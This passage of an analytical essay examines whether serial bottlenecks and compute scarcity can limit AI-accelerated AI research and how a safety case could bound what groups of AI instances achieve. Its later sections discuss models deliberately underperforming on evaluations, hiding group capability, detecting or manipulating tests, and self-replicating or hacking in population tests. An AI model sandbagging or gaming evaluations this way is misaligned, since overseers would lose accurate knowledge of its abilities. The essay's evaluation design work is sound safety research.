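Newman's concession was limited, because Greenblatt's definition settles only what happens after full automation. Newman's arithmetic still applies to the period before it, when AI is good at some research tasks and poor at others. Lifland also said in the comments that data collection should probably count separately from the work the milestones cover, which leaves at least one activity that could become the slow 1%.

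That 1% would not stay fixed either. In the economic model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the share of research tasks that only humans can do shrinks as the technology improves, so a developer who measures the share today learns only the current ceiling. If every doubling of the technology halved that share, Newman's ceiling would rise from 100 to 200 after one doubling and to 800 after three.

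### Serial steps and scarce inputs

Greenblatt agreed with Newman that the speedups in AI 2027 are probably too high, but for another reason. He asked readers to imagine copying the thousand best mathematicians a billion times each and running the copies at 1,000 times human speed. Pure mathematics needs hardly any equipment, so he expected progress to be more than 1,000 times as fast. But AI researchers have to train models to test their ideas, and a company has a limited number of chips for training. Greenblatt concluded that any limit after full automation has to come from computing power (compute).

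A shortage of compute differs from a serial bottleneck, though the two can look alike. If a laboratory plans 1,000 experiments that each occupy one machine for a day, and it owns ten machines, the experiments take 100 days. No experiment needs another's result, so the serial fraction calculated from their dependencies is only 0.001. Hiring more researchers would not shorten the work, but 90 more machines would cut it to ten days. Spending more cannot remove a serial step, whereas a limit caused by a scarce input lasts only as long as the scarcity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If a laboratory's share stayed constant, a limit set by its chips would more than triple each year.

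Researchers can also make better use of the machines they have, for example by testing ideas on small models first. How far this goes depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. It is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. Economists often combine the two inputs in this formula, where K is compute, L is labour and γ is the weight of compute:

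research effort = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

If σ is 0.5, both exponents outside and inside the brackets become −1. With compute fixed at 1 and labour increased N-fold, research effort is then

1 / (γ + (1 − γ) / N)

This is Amdahl's formula with γ in place of f. A shortage of compute can therefore produce the same curve as a serial bottleneck, even if no step has to wait for another. An assessor who sees a speedup level off can't tell from the curve which one caused it.

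For other values of σ the result can be very different. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries account for about a third of the cost of developing a model. With labour at a third and compute at two thirds, research effort rises as follows when labour grows and compute doesn't:

| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10-fold | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
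| 100-fold | 1.5 | 4.6 | 20 |
| No limit | 1.5 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

When σ is below 1, labour and compute are complements, so a fixed amount of compute limits research effort however much labour is added. When σ is 1 or above, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute.

The last column uses an estimate from Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected data for 2014 to 2024 on staff, wages, compute and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and examined how compute per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to staff. In their first model σ is 2.58, so labour easily replaces compute. Their second model counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and each experiment needs more compute as those models grow. The estimate of σ then falls to −0.10,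 which economic theory doesn't allow but which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

The data can't show which model is right, because there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the figures for research compute are largely assumed. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. It means that the second model assumes, in effect, that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used far more of its 2024 compute for experiments (90%) than for final training runs (10%). Nobody has shown that the ratio is equally wrong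 in every year, which would make the error harmless.

The value of σ also affects whether automated research could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and Wu write the rate at which algorithms improve as

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × (research effort)^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and θ is a constant. φ describes whether ideas get easier or harder to find as A rises. λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, 100 times the effort gives ten times the progress, with no upper limit like the one a serial fraction imposes.

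Once AI does the research, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. If σ is above 1, research effort grows in proportion to A, and the rate of improvement grows as A to the power φ + λ. Progress becomes explosive if φ + λ exceeds 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If σ is below 1, compute caps research effort, and an explosion requires φ alone to exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

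### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI research has already reached self-sustaining acceleration, rather than how high a ceiling is. In self-sustaining acceleration, AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in staff, compute or other outside inputs. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which the research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks.

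Suppose a new model scores one point higher on the index than the last. The new model makes research more productive, the extra research improves the algorithms, and better algorithms raise the next model's score. The acceleration sustains itself if the first point leads to at least one more. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a 1% increase in research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They also estimate that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. One point therefore has to raise research productivity by at least about 15% (1/0.065) to produce another.

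Cunningham and colleagues use Anthropic to estimate the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI for engineers. In an Anthropic survey published in April 2026, staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, each point leads to just over half a point more, so the feedback speeds up progress but doesn't sustain itself. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true gain per point further below the threshold for self-sustaining progress. But they also expect the gain per point to be rising.

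The margin between 9% and the 15% threshold is uncertain. The threshold assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a 2024 estimate that covers only the first stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold a year for the whole training process. If that is right and research effort still only triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9%. Research effort may be growing faster too, which would raise the threshold again. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

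In their model, Cunningham and colleagues treat bottlenecks mainly as reasons why an acceleration might stop. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any compute, training would still need half as much as before. AI progress would speed up for a while and then slow down, which they call a growth spurt. Some improvements also have a limit of their own. If software uses half of a chip's capacity, research can at most double that.

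*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves algorithms to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low ones. More such robots would clear the low branches sooner but still couldn't reach the high ones. This limit is closer to inability at a particular step, and it lasts only until a more capable agent is available. It does not come from the order of the work or a shortage of chips.

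### Anthropic's threshold and the step from staff to progress

Anthropic's threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research is a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 model, Anthropic concludes that the model does not cross this threshold. The company describes Opus 5 as about as good at AI research as Claude Mythos 5 and "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers.

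A model that can't replace staff may still speed up research, so the company also has to estimate the effect on overall progress from the gains its staff report. For Claude Mythos Preview, staff reported a fourfold gain, and the company estimated an overall effect well short of twofold. The table above suggests that this estimate is reasonable. If staff became four times as productive with the same compute, research effort would rise between 1.3-fold and 1.8-fold, depending on σ.

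The same reasoning would not be enough for a model that made staff ten times as productive. Research effort would then rise 1.4-fold if σ is 0.5, but 3.2-fold if it is 2.58. The conclusion would depend on σ, for which Whitfill and Wu found two incompatible values. A company that expects a compute bottleneck to keep it below the threshold therefore needs its own evidence on how well labour replaces compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

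Critics have focused on the quality of the staff reports. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Hjalmar Wijk had raised a similar objection to the Claude Opus 4.5 card in November 2025, in a thread quoted in *wunan's shortform*. That card reported a median gain of twofold and a mean above threefold among heavy users, and Wijk thought it offered very little evidence against an imminent dramatic acceleration. He suspected that the reported gains were inflated, which would make the model safer than the survey implied but the survey less useful.

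Estimates of the speedup may err in either direction. People who have just received a better model tend to think of the tasks that used to fill their day and now take minutes, and to overlook the slower tasks that have replaced them, so their estimates may be too high. But an estimate based on Amdahl's law is too low if a company can still progress while doing less of the slow work and more of the fast work.

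### What the companies report about themselves

OpenAI reported that in mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour (Fortune, 2026). The company also said it had built the "automated research intern" it had promised for September, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what an agent's workday is worth. If it were worth as much as a person's, OpenAI's total labour would be about four times its human labour, and the gain in research effort, based on the first row of the table, would again be between 1.3-fold and 1.8-fold.

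Spending has risen faster. In an OpenAI chart described by Willison (2026), the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Cunningham and colleagues quote an OpenAI figure that the share of research compute devoted to coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

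Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* covers the same shift, from chatbots that supplied short code snippets to agents that write entire files. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it reports that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. It also reports that Mythos Preview beat human researchers at choosing what to do next 64% of the time, up from 50% for the previous year's Claude models.

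Almost all of these figures measure effort or activity, and they come from companies that sell the agents. Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much progress if a shortage of chips still delays experiments. The 64% is more informative because it concerns judgement. Newman and Greenblatt both treated the choice of experiments as decisive, Newman because AI might be slow to learn to choose well, and Greenblatt because good choices could make scarce compute go much further.

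### OpenAI's threshold in elapsed time

OpenAI's threshold does not require inferring overall progress from staff productivity. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists AI self-improvement as one of three kinds of capability that could create new risks of severe harm. A model reaches the highest level, Critical, if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it brings about an improvement as large as that from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time such a step took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and keeps this up for several months. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* quotes both criteria in full.

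Elapsed time already includes every serial step and every wait for chips, so nobody has to estimate f or σ to know whether the company has crossed the line. But to show in advance that it could not cross the line, a company would need a bound. In the framework's example, the step took about 20 weeks in 2024. If final training and testing took six of those weeks however much AI helped, no number of agents could speed up the cycle more than 3.3-fold, and the fivefold threshold would be out of reach. The weak point is the assumption that the six weeks are fixed, because the algorithmic research that this bottleneck is supposed to slow down also reduces the compute needed to train a model of given ability. If efficiency triples, a six-week training run might take two.

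The critic mainly objects that OpenAI's second test can't be measured, because the framework doesn't define a generation of improvement, say how to compare one with another, or specify how long "several months" is. In *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, the same critic argues that both tests come too late. Arithmetic supports this for the second test. If "several months" means three, a company on a four-week cycle would have completed three generations before it reached the threshold. At the pace of 2024, the same progress would have taken more than a year.

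The critic would instead halt development when an independent body finds that a model's time horizon has passed two months. METR defines this horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This test could trigger a halt before any acceleration happens, and the company would not be judging itself. But it measures what one model can do on separate tasks, so it would miss acceleration that comes from running many weaker agents at once. An evaluator would also need a large set of tasks that each take a skilled person two months, and would have to pay people to do them as a baseline.

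## What a sound version of the argument would have to show

A developer who wants to rely on a serial bottleneck needs evidence about groups as well as the order of the work. The conclusion depends on all six premises, so the safety case has to answer a defeater for each.

| Premise | How it can fail | Evidence that would answer the defeater |
|---|---|---|
| P1: one instance needs time T₁ | The instance works slowly on purpose, or lacks tools that users have | The shortest time of any successful attempt, with the best tools and extra training |
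| P2: at least a fraction f is serial | People mistake custom, permission or overhead for a dependency | For every step in the chain, a reason why nobody could start it earlier |
| P3: every group does the same work in the same order | A group finds a shorter route, guesses ahead or uses faster hardware | A search for other routes by people who gain from finding one, and timings on the fastest hardware |
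| P4: more instances only save time | Many attempts, or votes on each step, succeed where one attempt fails | Success rates for each group size, and for one instance with the whole group's budget |
| P5: a real deadline falls before f × T₁ | The product keeps its value, or somebody starts early | The event that ends the product's value, the latest date it could happen, and evidence that nobody has started |
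| P6: all of this lasts for the deployment window | A new model, tool or published method shortens the chain | New tests after each such change, and an expiry date |

Test results can supply only part of the evidence in the right-hand column. Lee and colleagues sort the evidence in AI safety cases into seven families, including empirical results, formal methods, expert judgement and data from use. P1 and P4 need mainly empirical results, but P2 needs a proof or a physical measurement, and P3 depends on how thoroughly experts have searched for another route.

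### A test programme on harmless tasks

For the empirical part, the developer could choose several harmless projects that resemble the dangerous task in length and in how the steps depend on each other. Candidates include replacing a billing system, translating a large program and writing a proof that software can check. Groups of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 instances would attempt each project, with the same model, tools and computing power per instance. The developer would give them a goal but no plan, so that they could reorganise the work.

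The evaluators need to record both whether each group succeeds and how long it takes. If a large group succeeds where a single instance with the same total budget fails, that is evidence against P4. If a group finishes in less than f × T₁, at least one of the first three premises is false. A slow finish proves much less, because the group may have organised itself badly.

In the closest existing experiment, Zhan and colleagues changed only the number of agents and scored the unfinished programs at intervals. On pandoc, eight agents had passed 30% of the tests at the 90-minute check, and 128 agents had done so at the 30-minute check. Sixteen times as many agents therefore reached the same score in about a third of the time.

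A safety case would need some changes to that design. The single instance should continue past the six-hour limit, to show whether it ever catches up. Evaluators should also try several ways of organising each group, including one in which a skilled person supplies the plan, and report the best result rather than the average, since a capable attacker would use the best method. They also need repeated runs, because a group of 256 that fails all ten runs could still have a true success rate as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). With 30 failures in 30 runs, the upper limit is about 10%.

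Meanwhile, a separate team would look for other routes. It should be rewarded for finding one, as the winners of Karp's prize were. This team could also write the "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues recommend reviewers read alongside the safety case, which in effect puts the AI system on trial.

Having two teams work independently would also give a rough estimate of how many routes are still missing. Suppose the first team finds ten routes and the second finds eight, including four of the first team's ten, or 40%. If the second team's eight routes are also 40% of all routes, there are about 20, of which the teams have found 14. The true number is probably higher, because both teams are likely to miss the routes that are hard to find.

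The developer then calculates the minimum completion time for the fastest route anyone has found. In the billing project, this is the 40-day route that moves the regions' records at the same time, even if every group in the tests took the 80-day route.

### A margin, and ranges instead of single figures

There may be a faster route than the fastest one known, so the bound also needs a margin. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise developers to set thresholds with enough room for errors in estimating risk. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also calls for a margin, one that allows for improvements after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, and the past accuracy of similar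 assessments.

Bounds on time have been too high before. Rivest designed his time-lock puzzle to last 35 years, and it lasted 20. If the original 80-day estimate for the billing project were wrong by the same proportion, the minimum would be 46 days. One precedent can't determine how large the margin should be, but it suggests that a few days are not enough.

Uncertainty about T₁ and f matters even more. Suppose that after the tests, the developer can say only that one instance would need between 200 and 400 days for the billing project, and that f is between 0.05 and 0.25. The minimum completion time in days is then:

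| | f = 0.05 | f = 0.15 | f = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T₁ = 200 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| T₁ = 300 | 15 | 45 | 75 |
| T₁ = 400 | 20 | 60 | 100 |

The minimum could be anywhere from 10 to 100 days, so the developer can't rule out a group that meets the 60-day deadline. If every combination in these ranges is equally likely, the minimum exceeds 60 days in about 23% of cases.

The developer would need better evidence about both numbers. Even if f were certainly 0.25, a T₁ of 200 days would give a minimum of 50 days, which is short of the 60-day deadline. The bound has to hold at the low end of both ranges, because the true values could lie there. If further work raised the low ends to 350 days and 0.18, the minimum would be 63 days, only three days more than the deadline. A developer who wanted the minimum to be one and a half times the deadline would have to show at least 90 days.

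### Groups larger than any tested

Even if none of the groups in the test programme comes near the deadline, the developer needs a seventh premise to apply the results to larger groups, which is that they can't do anything important that 256 instances could not. This premise, like the other six, can be false. OpenAI has already run about 10,000 agents on one problem, roughly 40 times as many as the largest group in the programme.

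Zhan and colleagues' results show how inaccurate extrapolating from a trend can be. Between one agent and eight, the average score on their five projects rose by 1.4 percentage points, or just under half a point per doubling. Extrapolating that trend to 128 agents gives a score of about 22.5%, but they scored 28.8%. Between eight agents and 32, the score rose faster, by 2.9 points per doubling, and extrapolating from that gives 32.4% for 128 agents. Chance probably explains some of this variation, since there were only five projects, but an assessor with results for only a handful of group sizes would have the same problem.

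Larger groups also worked differently. Every agent had the same instructions apart from its identification number. Groups of eight agreed on interfaces and then wrote their parts separately. In a group of 32, one agent found a fault in work that several others had approved, and they withdrew their approval until the author fixed it. Agents in a group of 128 chose reviewers for their experience and agreed on a procedure for merging code, which others then copied. With 1,024, several agents specialised in merging, and when an agent failed, others with the same expertise could take over. Tests of small groups would not have revealed these habits, some of which catch errors and so matter for P4.

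Crawley and Tanaka propose approaching large groups of agents gradually, which they call "population pacing". Developers would run larger and larger populations in controlled environments and measure how often the agents succeed at hacking or at copying themselves to outside computers. Crawley and Tanaka call this testing "ecological red teaming". Developers would use the results to estimate the size at which a population could start to grow by itself. They would then keep deployments below that size and repeat the process for every new generation of models.

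Gradual increases make each extrapolation shorter. Three more fourfold steps would take a developer from 256 instances to about 16,000. But the developer still has to predict the threshold before reaching it, and the public data are a poor basis for that prediction. OpenAI's published results for groups of up to 16 agents include neither the number of trials nor the margin of error. Increasing the number gradually also works only for instances that the developer controls. Someone who steals the model can run as many as their computers allow.

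The seventh premise is unnecessary where the bound comes from a physical process that every route must include.

### Cost, deliberate failure and unsuitable proxies

Testing large groups is expensive. Carlini's two-week compiler project cost about $1,250 for each of its 16 agents. At that price, one run at each of the five group sizes would need 341 agents and cost about $426,000, three quarters of it for the group of 256. Thirty runs of the largest group would cost $9.6 million. To bring the upper limit on its success rate below 1%, that group would have to fail about 300 times in a row, which would cost $96 million for a single project.

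The true cost may be lower, because each agent in a group may do less than an agent working alone. Crawley and Tanaka's analysis of OpenAI's data implies that 16 agents wrote about 4.5 times as many tokens as one agent on the exploit-writing test, and about seven times as many on a web-search test. A company that trains frontier models can afford a few large runs but probably won't pay for hundreds. The tests can therefore show that a group is dangerous, but they can hardly rule out a small chance that it succeeds.

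The model might also fail on purpose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that AI models may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests. A model could raise T₁ by working slowly alone, and it could also hide what groups can do by cooperating badly. Clymer and colleagues regard training on human demonstrations of the task as the best safeguard. Failure after this training is strong evidence of inability, but only for the strategies in the demonstrations. The safeguard is weaker for groups because the demonstrations would have to show how to divide the task among 256 instances, and nobody may know the best way to do that.

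A developer may object that the proxy tasks are easier to divide than the real one. A software project with thousands of automatic tests suits a large group, for example, but the dangerous task may have no such tests. The programme would then overstate what groups could do on the real task, and a safe model might fail the assessment. That error is far less dangerous to the public than using a proxy with a long chain of steps that the real task lacks, which makes every group look slow. A large group's failure on work that is easy to divide is also stronger evidence about the real task than failure on an awkward proxy. The developer should therefore choose proxies that are at least as easy to divide as the real task, and explain any remaining differences.

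### What the EU Code and Anthropic's policy ask for

The EU Code comes close to requiring tests of groups but doesn't mention them directly. Its list of possible sources of risk includes parallelisation, access to other AI systems, and collusion between models. Providers must be as able as likely attackers to get the most out of a model, and must test it with software and tools equivalent to those they expect in use. Under that rule, a company whose product runs a hundred agents on one job would find it hard to defend testing only one agent. But the appendix on model evaluations specifies no group size. It asks for enough computing power to run evaluations in parallel, though this could just mean running separate tests at the same time.

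For protecting models against theft, the Code describes a non-state attacker with the equivalent of ten experienced security professionals, several months and up to €1 million. With the full €1 million, such an attacker could run 800 instances for two weeks at the price of the compiler project, counting a euro as a dollar. That is more than three times the largest group in the test programme.

The Code also requires providers to report the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for releasing a model would no longer hold. For a serial-fraction bound, these would include a shorter route, a faster model and an earlier start. The Code is voluntary, and according to the European Commission, its safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed there would be five to 15 such providers.

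Anthropic's policy takes groups into account in its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if it meets the other test, the doubling in the pace of progress. Replacing a whole research staff would in practice take many instances, so the first test is a standard for collective capability. The definition doesn't say how many instances evaluators should test, so the company could still judge whether a model meets that standard from single instances and a staff survey.

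Some developers do give a model several attempts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records cyber evaluations that count an exercise as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. These evaluations partly cover the risk that a model succeeds by trying the whole task many times, but because the attempts are separate, they don't test instances that divide the work or check each other.

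### Where a serial bottleneck can still carry weight

The argument is strongest when the serial part is a physical process of known length, an outside event sets the deadline, and the claim has an expiry date. Suppose a health ministry will decide on 1 October whether to buy a new two-dose vaccine. It accepts only trials on Moderna's timetable, which takes at least 42 days from the first dose. The first doses leave the factory on 1 September, so no trial can start earlier. No number of AI instances could then produce a trial result before 13 October.

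The developer needs no estimate of T₁ or f here, because the calendar gives the minimum directly. The timetable is only a rule, but the group can't ignore it, because the ministry that made it also makes the decision. An assessor would still have to check that the ministry would reject weaker evidence, such as antibody levels.

The safety case would claim that no group can have a trial result before 13 October, and it would expire on that day. If the ministry postponed its decision to 1 November, the developer would need other evidence for the last 19 days.
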